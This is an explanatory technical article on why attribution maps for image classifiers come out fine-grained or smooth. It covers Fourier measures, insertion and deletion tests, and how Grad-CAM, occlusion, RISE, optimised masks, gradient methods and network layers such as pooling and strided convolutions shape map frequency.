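# High-frequency and low-frequency attribution maps: what fine-grained and smooth explanations of image classifiers show

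## What does the spatial frequency of an attribution map mean?

An image classifier is a program that uses the pixel values of a picture to assign it to one of a fixed set of classes, such as "goldfish" or "gazelle". Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, and nobody can tell why a network chose a class for a particular photograph just by reading the millions of numbers inside it. People commonly try to explain the choice with an attribution map, which is an array the size of the image containing scores for how important each pixel or region is to the classifier's output. They usually view it as a heat map.

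Different attribution methods can produce very different maps for the same classifier and the same photograph of an animal. Some produce a fine speckle, in which a bright pixel may be right next to a dark one. Others produce a soft blob over the animal's head. Researchers usually describe this difference in terms of spatial frequency, which is how fast a pattern varies across an image, measured in cycles per image. A fine-grained map has much of its power at high spatial frequencies, while a smooth map has nearly all of it at low ones.

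Researchers have disagreed for years about what the speckle means. In *SmoothGrad*, Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017) wrote that one cannot know in advance whether the apparent noise reflects how networks really classify images or has a more superficial cause. Many later papers tend to treat it as a nuisance. For example, *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) describes high-frequency details as often containing noise and proposes a method that introduces them last. "Frequency" can describe at least three different things here, so it helps to specify which one is meant before taking a side.

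### From class score to map

A classifier computes a score for every class and picks the class with the highest one. S(x) is the score of one class on an image x. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) starts with the simplest case, a linear classifier, S(x) = w·x + b, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight, adds up the results and adds a constant. In this case, the size of a pixel's weight measures how important that pixel is to the score.

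A deep network is far from linear, but a linear function approximates it near any given image. The weights of that approximation are the derivatives of S with respect to each pixel value, and together they form the input gradient. If the derivative at some pixel is 0.3, raising that pixel's value by 0.01 raises the score by about 0.003. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels has three values per pixel, so its input gradient has 150,528 entries. A single backward pass through the network computes all of them.

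Simonyan and colleagues turned the gradient into a picture by dropping the signs and keeping the largest of the three colour magnitudes at each pixel, which gives the simplest attribution map. They used the raw class score rather than the probability that the network derives from it, because the probability of "goldfish" can also rise when the scores of other classes fall. Dropping the signs affects the map's spatial frequency considerably.

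### Two rows of eight pixels

An attribution map one pixel high and eight pixels wide could be a striped row, 10101010, or a block row, 11110000. Both maps assign a credit of 1 to each of four pixels and differ only in how those pixels are arranged.

The Fourier transform rewrites such a row as a constant plus a sum of waves, each of which completes a whole number of cycles across the row. *Notes on Fourier Analysis* (Fleet and Jepson, 2005) describes this as an orthonormal change of basis, which expresses the same row in other coordinates without losing information. The power at a frequency is the squared size of the coefficient for that wave. Because a change of basis of this kind preserves lengths up to a fixed factor, the total power in the common unscaled form of the transform is 8 times the sum of the row's squared values. Both rows have four ones, so the total is 32 for each. The power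 of the constant term is the square of the row's sum, which is 16 for both rows, and the waves account for the other 16.

So the rows match in total credit, in constant power and in remaining power. The striped row has all of its remaining 16 at 4 cycles. The block row has 13.66 at 1 cycle and 2.34 at 3 cycles, which is about 85% and 15%, with nothing at 2 or 4. (The part at 3 cycles is there because the block has a sharp edge, which a single slow wave cannot reproduce.)

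If we now average neighbouring pixels in pairs (one with two, three with four, and so on), the striped row becomes eight pixels of 0.5, while the block row doesn't change. Pairwise averaging is a crude low-pass filter, an operation that keeps slow variation and weakens fast variation. Smoothing an attribution map has the same effect on a larger scale. Averaging preserves the total credit, but in the striped row it erases which pixel in each pair received it. The flat row is wrong at every pixel if the classifier used only the odd-numbered pixels, but it is an improvement if the stripes were an accident of the method. We can't tell which is true from the row alone.

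The frequencies stop at 4 because each cycle needs at least two samples, one for the crest and one for the trough, so N samples in a line can represent at most N/2 cycles. A faster wave produces the same samples as a slower one. For example, a cosine wave of 5 cycles, sampled at eight points, takes exactly the same values as one of 3 cycles. An image 224 pixels on each side can therefore hold up to 112 cycles along a row or a column. Diagonal patterns can reach about 158, because the frequency of a two-dimensional pattern combines its horizontal and vertical frequencies. Because of the same sampling limit, an attribution method that scores an image on a 7-by-7 grid and then enlarges the result can represent only three full cycles in each direction, however fine the patterns that the classifier uses.

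### Measures of map frequency

Real maps have power at every frequency at once, and researchers have boiled this down in several ways that do not quite agree.

In *Saliency Strikes Back*, Muzellec, Fel and colleagues (2024) use the Fourier signature. They take the two-dimensional Fourier transform of each map, average the amplitude of each coefficient over 1,000 images, and then average over all directions at each frequency. This gives a curve of amplitude against frequency. They fit a straight line to the curve and call its slope the power/frequency slope, although the curve shows amplitude rather than power. A steeply negative slope means a smooth map, and a slope near zero means plenty of high-frequency signal.

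*Fourier Sensitivity and Regularization of Computer Vision Models* (Krishnamachari, Ng and Foo, 2023), which studies input gradients rather than attribution maps in general, adds up the power around each circle instead of averaging it, and divides by the total power excluding the constant term. Two papers can plot quite different curves for the same map if one sums and the other averages. For example, a map of random noise has a flat Fourier signature, since all its coefficients are equally strong on average. But its circle totals rise with frequency, because a circle of radius 100 passes through roughly ten times as many coefficients as a circle of radius 10.

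A single number makes maps easier to compare. In *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations*, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues (2025) define the expected frequency of a map as its average spatial frequency, weighted by the power at each frequency. In their experiments, they first replace the gradient values with their ranks, so that a few enormous values cannot dominate, and then normalise the spectrum so that the weights add up to one. Without the constant term, the striped row has an expected frequency of 4 cycles, and the block row has 0.854 × 1 + 0.146 × 3, or about 1.29. The average loses information, because a map with half its power at 1 cycle and half at 3 gets the same value, 2, as a map with all its power at 2.

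Total variation is the sum of the absolute differences between neighbouring pixels, so it needs no Fourier transform. Herdt, Schmidt and colleagues (2024) used it to measure checkerboard noise in attribution maps. They first subtracted each map's mean and divided by its mean absolute value, so that increasing the contrast would not count as adding noise.

| | Striped row, 10101010 | Block row, 11110000 |
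|---|---|---|
| Total credit | 4 | 4 |
| Power apart from the constant | 16 | 16 |
| Where that power lies | all at 4 cycles | 85% at 1 cycle, 15% at 3 |
| Slope of amplitude from 1 to 4 cycles | +1.2 | −0.68 |
| Expected frequency, without the constant | 4 | 1.29 |
| Total variation, after rescaling | 14 | 2 |
| After averaging in pairs | flat | unchanged |

On these rows all the measures agree about which is finer. None of them bears on which is correct.

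### Insertion and deletion scores

An attribution map is correct, or faithful, to the degree that it shows what the classifier actually uses. Nobody can observe faithfulness directly, and comparing the map with a box that a person drew around the object is not a reliable test. *RISE* (Petsiuk, Das and Saenko, 2018) gives an example. If a classifier recognises cars by the road underneath them, a map that highlights the road is faithful, but it would score poorly against a box around the car.

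They proposed two tests that don't involve people. The deletion test removes pixels from the image, starting with those that the map ranks highest, and tracks the classifier's probability for the class. The deletion score is the area under that curve, so lower is better. If the probability starts at 0.9 and falls in a straight line to zero by the time a tenth of the pixels are gone, the score is 0.045. If the same fall is spread over the removal of all the pixels, the score is 0.45. The insertion test instead adds pixels in the map's order to an empty or blurred starting image, and a larger area is better. Each score lies between 0 and 1. Muzellec and colleagues subtract the deletion score from the insertion score and call the difference faithfulness, a convenient shorthand for what is only an estimate of that property.

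The results of deletion and insertion tests depend on what replaces the missing pixels and on when the test stops. Petsiuk and colleagues used a constant value for deletion and a blurred copy of the photograph for insertion. They point out that the classifier may label an oval patch of pixels inserted on a plain canvas as a balloon. Blurring does not work for deletion, because a good classifier can fill in a small blurred region from its surroundings and the low frequencies that remain. *Explanation-based Training with Differentiable Insertion/Deletion Metric-aware Regularizers* (2023) notes that the test usually runs through every pixel, but that some studies stop after 50%, 30% or even 3.6% of them.

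The scores probably depend partly on a map's frequency itself, which may explain some of the gap between the scores of smooth and fine-grained maps. *Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) varied the coarseness of its own method's grid on 1,000 photographs and found that spread-out maps did better on insertion, while sharper ones did better on deletion. Deleting the top pixels of a speckled map also leaves isolated dots scattered across the photograph, and small changes of this kind can change a classifier's confidence a lot, whether or not the pixels carried evidence. Petsiuk and colleagues avoided independent changes to single pixels for this reason when they designed the masks for their own attribution method.

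### Three different frequencies

So far, "frequency" has meant the frequency of the attribution map, not of the image content that the classifier uses. A classifier might recognise a cat by its outline, which is a low-frequency pattern, or by the texture of its fur, which is a high-frequency one. *Beyond Compression* (2026) summarises earlier findings that standard classifiers often rely on texture more than on overall shape, and that they can be sensitive to high-frequency patterns that people hardly notice.

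Function frequency is how fast the classifier's output oscillates as pixel values change. It is a property of the classifier, not of any image. For example, if an image has a single pixel whose value x runs from 0 to 1, and the score is sin(20πx), the score goes up and down ten times as the pixel brightens, even though one pixel has no spatial pattern. Conversely, a linear classifier on eight pixels with the weights +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on has weights that alternate as fast as eight pixels allow, but its score changes in a straight line as any pixel brightens.

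Function frequency and spatial frequency are easy to confuse because both involve a Fourier transform and the literature uses the letter ω for both. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025), in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods*, work with function frequency and warn that their waves run along the values of each pixel, not across the image. However, Mehrpanah, Gamba and colleagues argue that in data such as photographs, where neighbouring pixels are strongly correlated, a trained network with more power at very high function frequencies will also have an input gradient with more power at very high spatial frequencies. Their argument starts from functions with at least one sharp change, so the linear classifier above does not refute it, but the classifier does show that the connection does not follow from the definitions alone.

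### The link between the gradient and image frequencies

In one special case, the frequency of the map is exactly linked to the frequency of the image content, and this link follows from the chain rule alone.

Write the image as a sum of waves, x = Σₖ cₖφₖ, where each φₖ is a wave pattern scaled to length one and cₖ is the amount of it in the image. Write g(p) for the input gradient at pixel p. Now increase the amount of one wave, cₖ, by a tiny δ. Every pixel p then changes by δφₖ(p), and each of these changes moves the score by the gradient at that pixel times the change. Adding up over the pixels and dividing by δ gives

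∂S/∂cₖ = Σₚ g(p) φₖ(p).

The right-hand side is the formula for the Fourier coefficient of g at wave k. So the Fourier transform of the input gradient is also a gradient. For each spatial frequency, it gives how fast the score would change if the image contained slightly more of that frequency.

Krishnamachari and colleagues prove a general form of this, which they call the basis trick. It holds for any change of coordinates that preserves lengths, including wavelets, and for any differentiable output. They apply it to the classifier's training loss instead of a class score. *Testing predictions of representation cost theory with CNNs* (2022) uses the same fact to compute derivatives of networks along Fourier waves, which it averages over 5,000 small photographs.

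For a linear classifier whose eight weights alternate between +1 and −1, the input gradient equals the weights for every image. Adding 0.1 times this striped pattern to an image raises the score by 0.8. Brightening every pixel by 0.1, or adding a wave of 1, 2 or 3 cycles, does not change the score. The Fourier transform of the weights is nonzero only at 4 cycles, so the gradient has the same frequency as the image content that this classifier responds to.

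A classifier can be sensitive to a frequency without using it much. In a linear classifier, a frequency's contribution to the score is the classifier's sensitivity to it times the amount of it in the image, and that amount may be tiny. For example, the weights 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0, 2, 0 have as much power at 4 cycles as in the constant term. But if the classifier is given only images made of pairs of equal pixels, such as 11110000, its score is just the total brightness, because these images contain no 4-cycle pattern. Photographs are a milder case because their energy falls off rapidly at high frequencies, as Krishnamachari and colleagues note. The gradient also measures only the effect of small changes. As Smilkov and colleagues mention, an important feature can saturate the score, so that changing it slightly has almost no effect even though removing it would have a large one.

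### What absolute values do to the link

The link holds for the signed gradient. Most displays, from Simonyan and colleagues onwards, show its absolute value, and that breaks it.

Suppose a linear classifier on a row of 224 pixels has weights that follow a cosine wave of 50 cycles. The signed gradient correctly has all its power at 50 cycles. Taking the absolute value turns every trough into a crest, so the pattern repeats twice as often and has a positive mean. This constant term holds about 81% of the total power, and about 95% of the remainder is at 100 cycles. The rest comes from weaker, faster waves that exceed the sampling limit of 112 cycles and so appear at lower frequencies, such as 24 cycles. The absolute value has no power at 50 cycles, the only frequency to which this classifier responds.

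For the alternating weights on eight pixels, taking the absolute value turns +1, −1, +1, −1 into 1, 1, 1, 1, a flat row. A viewer would think the classifier responds to overall brightness, but brightening the whole image doesn't change this classifier's score. Taking absolute values can therefore either double the frequency of a map or remove its variation entirely.

People still have decent reasons for dropping the signs. Smilkov and colleagues find that a positive gradient indicates evidence for the class on handwritten digits, which are always white on black. On ordinary photographs, they found that absolute values gave clearer pictures, perhaps because the sign depends on context. A ball has a negative gradient if it is dark on a bright background and a positive one if it is white on a dark background. The absolute value still shows where the gradient is large, but its spectrum no longer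 gives the classifier's sensitivity to each frequency. The same is true if one takes the largest of the three colour channels, or replaces values by ranks before measuring the expected frequency. Krishnamachari and colleagues want to measure sensitivities, so they keep the signs and average the colour channels before computing the spectrum.

Petsiuk and colleagues mention grass as a cue that a classifier might learn to use for detecting cows. Suppose a classifier relies on the fine texture of the blades, a pattern of around 50 cycles per image, in a photograph with lawn in the lower half and sky in the upper half, and that every patch of lawn counts equally. The signed input gradient would show a fast ripple across the lower half and nothing above it, and its Fourier transform would peak near 50 cycles. Taking absolute values and averaging over a few neighbouring pixels would remove the ripple,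 leaving a uniformly bright lower half and a dark upper half, with roughly four-fifths of the map's non-constant power at one cycle per image. This smooth map would correctly show where the evidence lies, but its low frequency would come from the size of the lawn, so it would be a mistake to infer that the classifier relies on broad shapes.

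## Why do some methods give fine-grained maps and others smooth ones?

The finest detail an attribution map can show depends on how many separate values the method computes and how it spreads them over the image. For a 224-by-224 photograph, the limit ranges from about three cycles per image for a 7-by-7 grid to 112 for the full pixel grid.

### Methods that compute a value for every pixel

The plain input gradient can produce a fine-grained map because it gives each pixel its own derivative and has no step that makes neighbouring pixels' derivatives similar. How much these derivatives differ depends partly on the network's architecture.

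Gradient times input multiplies each derivative by the pixel's value. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) derive it by treating deletion as multiplication by a mask, where 1 leaves a pixel unchanged and 0 blacks it out. When the mask is 1 everywhere, the derivative of the score with respect to a pixel's mask value is the input gradient at that pixel times the pixel's value. They take this step because a linear classifier's gradient is the same for every image, so it can't show what mattered in a particular one.

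Multiplying the gradient by the photograph also mixes the photograph's frequencies into the map. If the gradient contains a wave of 50 cycles and the photograph a wave of 10, their product contains waves of 40 and 60. Smilkov and colleagues point out that an edge between black and white in the photograph can therefore produce an edge in the map even if the gradient has none. They also note that if black has the value 0, a black ball on a white background is always zero in the map, even when the classifier correctly recognises it.

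Integrated Gradients computes the input gradient at many points along a straight line from a baseline image, often a black one, to the photograph. It then averages these gradients and multiplies the result by the difference between the photograph and the baseline. The method is meant to catch features that have already saturated the score. Averaging may cancel some of the grain, but it treats each pixel separately, so the map can still contain detail as fine as 112 cycles. With a black baseline, the multiplication also brings in the photograph's edges, as it does in gradient times input.

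Many networks contain rectifiers (ReLUs), which pass positive values on and replace negative ones with zero. Guided backpropagation changes the backward pass by also discarding negative gradient values at each rectifier. Smilkov and colleagues found that it gave the sharpest maps of the methods they compared but often failed on images with a uniform background. It was also the weakest at separating two objects in one photograph, so its sharpness is not evidence that it explains the class decision more precisely.

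SmoothGrad adds different random noise to many copies of the photograph and averages their input gradients. Because it averages across copies rather than across neighbouring pixels, it also has no fixed frequency limit below 112 cycles. The noise scale largely determines how much grain remains.

### Grad-CAM and the 7-by-7 grid

Each layer of a convolutional network produces a stack of feature maps, which are grids recording how strongly a learned pattern is present at each position. The grids usually become coarser in later layers. In *Grad-CAM*, Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016) build their attribution map from the last convolutional layer, where they expect the best compromise between meaningful patterns and spatial detail.

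Write Aᵏ for the k-th feature map in that layer and S for the class score. Grad-CAM first averages the derivatives of S over all Z positions of each feature map:

αₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢⱼ ∂S/∂Aᵏᵢⱼ.

It then adds up the feature maps with these weights and replaces negative totals with zero:

L = ReLU(Σₖ αₖAᵏ).

Finally, bilinear interpolation enlarges L to the size of the photograph by filling in each pixel from the four nearest grid values.

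The first step averages the gradient over all positions, which removes its spatial variation. If the derivatives at four positions are 3, −1, 3 and −1, the step keeps only their average, 1. The gradient therefore sets the weight of each feature map, but the final map's spatial information comes only from the feature maps.

The size of the grid limits how much detail the map can show. Selvaraju and colleagues give it as 14 by 14 for VGG, an older standard network. ResNet-50, which many later comparisons use, halves the resolution five times, so a 224-pixel image becomes a 7-by-7 grid. Each cell is then 32 pixels across, and seven values in a row can hold at most 3.5 cycles per image, or three whole cycles. Interpolation leaves kinks that add some power above this limit, but they add no detail because the 49 grid values determine the entire map.

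Suppose the classifier relies on an animal's two eyes, and each eye activates only the cell that contains it. The map shows two peaks only if an inactive cell lies between the two active ones. Eyes less than 33 pixels apart therefore always merge into one peak or a short plateau. Between 33 and 63 pixels, the result depends on where the eyes fall on the grid, and from 64 pixels on they always separate. Real networks probably separate the eyes less well, because a value in the last layer typically draws on an area of the photograph much larger than its own cell.

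Interpolation also widens thin structures. If a vertical wire two pixels wide activates one column of cells, it appears in the map as a band 64 pixels wide in total and 32 pixels wide at half its peak value. The band peaks at the centre of the column, which can be about 16 pixels from the wire.

Selvaraju and colleagues illustrate this limit with a photograph of a cat that the network labels "tiger cat". Grad-CAM locates the cat, but its map is too coarse to show why the network predicted that kind of cat. They found that maps from an earlier layer, which has a finer grid, were worse at distinguishing classes, so they multiply the enlarged Grad-CAM map by the output of guided backpropagation. The product shows stripes, pointed ears and eyes.

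The fine detail in this combination comes entirely from guided backpropagation, whose maps for "cat" and "dog" are nearly identical. In one test, 43 online workers looked at maps of photographs containing two kinds of object and tried to name the one each map depicted. They were right 44% of the time with guided backpropagation alone and 61% with the combination. The coarse map evidently added class information that the sharp one lacked.

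### Occlusion and random masks

Other methods only query the classifier. They hide parts of the image, run the network and record how the score changes. Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, slid a grey square across photographs and plotted the probability of the correct class for each position of the square. Covering a Pomeranian's face made that probability drop sharply, and if the dog's ball was still visible, the network's top label became "tennis ball".

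The frequency of such an occlusion map is limited by the stride, which is the distance the square moves between measurements, and by the patch size, which is the width of the square. Petsiuk and colleagues used a 64-pixel square with a stride of 8 when they compared occlusion with their own method. This gives 21 positions in each direction and 441 runs of the network. A measurement every 8 pixels could record up to 14 cycles per image, but the patch blurs detail at much lower frequencies than that.

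Suppose every pixel contributes a fixed amount of evidence and covering a square patch 64 pixels wide removes the total beneath it. A pattern of 3.5 cycles per image repeats every 64 pixels, so the patch always covers exactly one cycle and the pattern vanishes from the map. A pattern of 5 cycles appears at about 22% of its strength, but with its sign reversed. When the patch is centred on a stripe of weak evidence, it also covers most of the two strong stripes beside it, so the map is brightest where the evidence is weakest. Spreading each score over the whole patch and averaging the overlaps corrects the sign, but leaves only 5% of the pattern's strength.

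Smaller patches raise the limit. A 35-pixel square, for example, moves the first vanishing point to 6.4 cycles. But a very small patch may remove too little to affect the score, and measuring each pixel separately would take 50,176 runs.

RISE hides many regions at once. To make each mask, it draws a 7-by-7 grid of random zeros and ones, enlarges it by bilinear interpolation to slightly more than the image size, and cuts out a window at a random offset of up to 32 pixels. Multiplying the photograph by this mask dims some regions and leaves others visible. Petsiuk and colleagues used 4,000 masks for VGG16 and 8,000 for ResNet-50, then averaged the masks, weighting each by the classifier's probability for the class. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) shows that, apart from the interpolation, each pixel's value is the mean prediction over the masks that leave it visible.

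Because RISE shifts its masks by random offsets, it has no fixed grid, unlike Grad-CAM, and its maps lose detail gradually as frequency rises. If evidence adds up as in the occlusion example and the cells are 32 pixels wide, the expected map keeps about 16% of the strength of a 3.5-cycle pattern and about 1.5% of a 5-cycle one.

Petsiuk and colleagues chose coarse masks partly because changing pixels independently can trigger erratic responses, and partly to save computation. There are 2 to the power 50,176 ways to switch the pixels of a 224-by-224 image on and off, but only 2 to the power 49 ways to fill a 7-by-7 grid. A few thousand masks are still a tiny sample, and Petsiuk and colleagues report that some maps contain background noise as a result. Because this noise is a weighted sum of smooth masks, it looks like soft blobs instead of speckle, so a map that looks smooth can still contain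 a lot of noise.

### Optimised masks

Another approach is to search for the best mask instead of averaging random ones. Fong and Vedaldi look for the smallest region whose deletion makes the class score drop sharply. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of attribution methods, summarises the quantity they minimise as the sum of the score after deletion, a penalty on the mask's size, and a penalty on its total variation.

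Fong and Vedaldi make their masks smooth in three ways. The mask has only 28 by 28 values, which limits it to 14 cycles across its width. They enlarge it eightfold and blur it with a Gaussian whose standard deviation is 5 pixels, which leaves about 62% of the amplitude of a 7-cycle pattern and 15% of a 14-cycle one. They also penalize differences between neighbouring mask values, cubing the size of each difference before adding them up. Ordinary total variation gives a rise from 0 to 1 the same penalty whether it takes one step or four. With cubing, the penalty is 1 for one step and 4 × (1/4)³, or 1/16, for four equal steps, so gradual edges are penalized much less than sharp ones.

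Fong and Vedaldi constrained their masks to be simple and regular because unconstrained searches gave strange results. In one photograph, the mask had elaborate swirls along the rim of a cup. In another, it added sharp artificial shapes to the sky instead of removing the pole, as it should have. These masks did lower the scores, so they revealed something real about the network. But Fong and Vedaldi wanted to describe its behaviour under normal conditions, and they argued that a simple, regular mask is closer to a natural change in an image. The smoothness of their maps therefore reflects an assumption about which changes should count, and citing it as evidence that the classifier uses broad regions would be circular.

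The three terms have no common unit, so different weights give different masks and there is no clear way to choose between them. *Understanding Deep Networks via Extremal Perturbations and Smooth Masks* (Fong, Patrick and Vedaldi, 2019) instead fixes the mask's area, for example at 5% or 20% of the image, and searches only among masks that are guaranteed to be smooth. It builds each mask by placing a copy of a fixed bump at every point of a rough mask, scaling each copy by the rough mask's value at that point, and taking the largest value at each pixel. This keeps an isolated peak at full height, whereas ordinary blurring would flatten it.

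They prove that the resulting mask can never change faster than the bump does. If the bump falls steadily from 1 to 0 over 20 pixels, stripes that alternate between 0 and 1 need at least 40 pixels per cycle, so a 224-pixel image fits at most 5.6 cycles. Narrower stripes must have lower contrast.

Optimised masks don't have to be this smooth. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues, 2026) gives the mask a separate value for every pixel and searches for a small set of pixels that preserves the network's output. The objective penalises the mask's size but not its roughness. To discourage artefacts, the method fills the hidden areas with blurred and distorted versions of the same photograph, and randomly crops, shifts and blurs the combined image during the search. The masks score competitively on insertion and deletion tests, so a smoothness penalty does not seem essential.

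At these settings, the ceilings for a 224-pixel image are as follows.

| Method | What limits the frequency | Ceiling, in cycles per image |
|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, guided backpropagation, SmoothGrad | pixel grid | 112 |
| Grad-CAM on ResNet-50 | 7-by-7 feature maps | 3.5 |
| Grad-CAM on VGG | 14-by-14 feature maps | 7 |
| Occlusion, 64-pixel square | patch size | 3.5, with weak traces above |
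| RISE | 32-pixel cells and random offsets | gradual, with little above 3.5 |
| Optimised mask, 28 by 28 | mask grid, then blur | 14 |
| Optimised mask, one value per pixel | pixel grid | 112 |

### Why smooth maps favour broad regions

Coarse masks cannot distinguish between classifiers that differ only within a cell. For example, in a row of eight pixels, the pixels might contribute 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 to one classifier's score and 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0 to another's. Covering the pixels in pairs lowers both scores by 1, 1, 0 and 0 in turn, so the two maps are identical, although the first classifier uses only two of the four pixels that the second uses.

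Coarse patches can also change which region ranks highest. Suppose each pixel of a two-pixel-wide wire carries evidence of 10, and each pixel of a lawn carries 1. A 64-by-64-pixel patch over the wire covers 128 of its pixels and removes evidence of 1,280, while the same patch over the lawn removes 4,096. The lawn therefore looks more than three times as important on the occlusion map, although each pixel of the wire matters ten times as much. The map ranks regions of that size correctly, but it is misleading when read as a ranking of pixels.

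*On Gradient-like Explanation under a Black-box Setting* (2023) recommends grouping pixels in large images by blurring the random masks, because neighbouring pixels tend to form patterns together and a blurred mask is more likely to remove a whole pattern. Deleting scattered pixels from a patch of fur may leave enough of the texture for the classifier to recognise it. The paper also says that blurring makes the explanation more useful but somewhat less correct, and advises against blurring when the input is small enough not to need it.

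### The measured difference

Muzellec and colleagues compared the Fourier signatures of these families of methods on a version of ResNet-50, averaging over 1,000 images. Methods that send gradients all the way back to the pixels had the most strength at high frequencies. Methods that only query the classifier, such as occlusion and RISE, had the least, and Grad-CAM and a close variant fell in between. The researchers report consistent results for ConvNeXt, a newer convolutional network, and for a vision transformer.

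This is roughly the order we would expect from the ceilings. Grad-CAM and RISE both start from a 7-by-7 grid on ResNet-50, but RISE averages over thousands of shifted masks, which probably smooths away the kinks that interpolation leaves in a Grad-CAM map. Long computing times also help to keep the query methods coarse. Explaining 100 images took less than a second with the plain gradient and more than ten minutes with RISE.

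Muzellec and colleagues interpret the extra high-frequency strength in gradient maps as contamination. The comparison with query methods can't establish this on its own, because those methods would give smooth maps even for a classifier that relied entirely on fine texture.

### Vision transformers

A vision transformer cuts the image into square patches and represents each as a list of numbers called a token. In every layer, attention weights determine how much information from the other tokens goes into each one. An extra token collects information for the class decision. With 16-pixel patches, a 224-pixel image gives a 14-by-14 grid, so a map with one value per patch can show at most 7 cycles across the image. The input gradient of the same network has one value per pixel, so its limit is 112 cycles.

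Attention rollout is a common way to get a map from attention weights. In each layer, it averages the heads, which are parallel sets of attention weights. It then adds the identity matrix, because each token also keeps its own content, and rescales every row to sum to 1. Multiplying the matrices of all the layers gives each patch's contribution to the extra token. The resulting map doesn't depend on which class is being explained. A gradient-weighted version replaces the average with a weighted sum, in which each head's weight is the mean derivative of the class score with respect to that head's attention.

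Kibria and Lafond (2026), in *Assessing Representation Semantics Under Language Pretraining in Fine-Grained Classification*, applied plain and gradient-weighted rollout to transformers they had trained to distinguish 200 bird species. In example maps, they found that plain rollout was smoother and more coherent, while gradient-weighted rollout had more high-frequency artefacts, especially in the background. They did not measure the spectra. They suggest that the difference probably comes from the sensitivity of gradients and from enlarging the maps from patches to pixels.

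Unequal head weights may explain the difference better than enlargement does. Suppose two heads give four neighbouring patches the values 0.3, 0.2, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, 0.3, 0.2, 0.3. Their plain average is a flat 0.25, but with weights of 1 and −0.5 the sum is 0.2, 0.05, 0.2, 0.05, which keeps the stripes. Enlargement is unlikely to explain the difference by itself, since both maps start on the same 14-by-14 grid. The gradient's spatial variation can't enter directly either, because each head contributes only one average.

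The background measurements are also less consistent than the example maps suggest. On the version of the smaller transformer that Kibria and Lafond trained only on class labels, the gradient-weighted form placed 69% of its attribution on the background, compared with 61% for plain rollout. On a larger transformer trained the same way, the order reversed, with 65% for the gradient-weighted form and 69% for plain rollout.

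## Where does the fine grain in gradient maps come from, and is it noise?

Researchers have traced much of the difference in input gradient between neighbouring pixels to the way networks reduce resolution and to the sharp bend in their rectifiers. One might otherwise expect neighbouring pixels to have similar derivatives, because photographs change slowly over most of their area and a convolutional network applies the same filters at every position.

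### Strided convolutions

A convolution slides a small grid of weights, the kernel, across its input. At each position it multiplies the weights by the values beneath them and adds the products. The stride is the distance between positions, and many networks use a stride of 2 to halve the resolution of their feature maps.

Herdt and colleagues give an example in which a 2-by-2 kernel is applied to a 16-by-16 image whose pixels all have the value 1. The kernel's weights are 1 and 1 in the top row and 1 and −1 in the bottom row. At stride 2, the kernel covers separate 2-by-2 blocks, so each pixel is multiplied by exactly one weight. The gradient of the summed outputs is therefore +1 at three pixels in every block and −1 at the bottom-right one. This pattern repeats every two pixels, and three quarters of its power is at 8 cycles per image in one or both directions, the highest frequency a 16-pixel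 row can represent. At stride 1, every pixel away from the border is multiplied by all four weights and gets a gradient of 1 + 1 + 1 − 1 = 2, so the interior of the gradient is flat.

The image in this example is uniform, so the pattern can't come from its content. A 3-by-3 kernel at stride 2 covers some pixels once, some twice and some four times, so even when all nine weights are 1, the gradient repeats the values 4, 2, 2 and 1 in every 2-by-2 block.

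A network that halves a 224-pixel image five times can add a pattern of this kind at each halving. The pattern repeats every two cells of the grid being halved, or every 2 pixels of the image at the first halving and every 32 at the last. Strides can therefore put regular patterns into the gradient at 112, 56, 28, 14 and 7 cycles per image, and the last two are not especially fine.

Herdt and colleagues measured how much roughness the checkerboard adds in hidden layers, where the gradient is taken with respect to a feature map instead of the pixels. At each strided layer except the first, they made four copies of the backward gradient, shifted each by zero or one cell along each axis, and averaged them. In the 16-by-16 example, this gives a flat 0.5. Averaging reduced the gradient's total variation by 13% on ResNet-50 and by about 20% across four networks, so by this measure most of the roughness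 remains without the checkerboard.

### Max pooling

Max pooling also lowers the resolution, by replacing each small window of values, often 2 by 2, with the largest one. In the backward pass, the whole gradient goes to the position that held the largest value, and the other positions get zero. Average pooling divides the gradient equally among the positions. With 2 by 2 windows and a gradient of 1 at every pooled value, average pooling returns 0.25 at every position, while max pooling returns a single 1 in each window, at a position that depends on the image.

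Muzellec and colleagues followed the gradient backwards through a ResNet-50 and computed the slope of its Fourier signature at every layer. A slope closer to zero means stronger high frequencies. The slope jumped towards zero wherever the network changed resolution and stayed roughly level in between. An untrained network with random weights had a similar profile, so training can't be the main cause. When they replaced max pooling with average pooling, the gradient's high frequencies became much weaker. They conclude that max pooling is the primary source of the grain.

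The ResNet comparison doesn't quite establish that, because the modified network also had average pooling in place of its strided convolutions, so the comparison can't separate the effect of pooling from that of striding. The jumps are also hard to interpret on their own. The feature maps on either side differ in size, which Muzellec and colleagues warn makes their slopes incomparable. Comparing the different networks at the same layer is safer.

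The results for VGG16 are easier to interpret because all of that network's convolutions have stride 1. The gradient gained high-frequency strength at each max pooling layer, and the convolutions then smoothed it. Average pooling reduced the high-frequency strength to below the level found after convolutions. In another test, reducing the stride of the max pooling from 2 to 1 reduced the grain, but increasing it to 4 made little difference. This makes sense because windows overlap at stride 1, so a value that is not the largest in one window may be the largest in the next.

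### Rectifiers

A rectifier's derivative is 0 for negative inputs and 1 for positive ones, so the gradient jumps when a small change to the image pushes the rectifier's input across zero.

Smilkov and colleagues showed how large these jumps can be. They moved in a straight line from a photograph to a copy with a little random noise added. A person could not tell the two ends apart, and the network classified every image on the line correctly. Yet the derivatives for a single pixel's three colour values changed substantially, even relative to the largest entry in the gradient.

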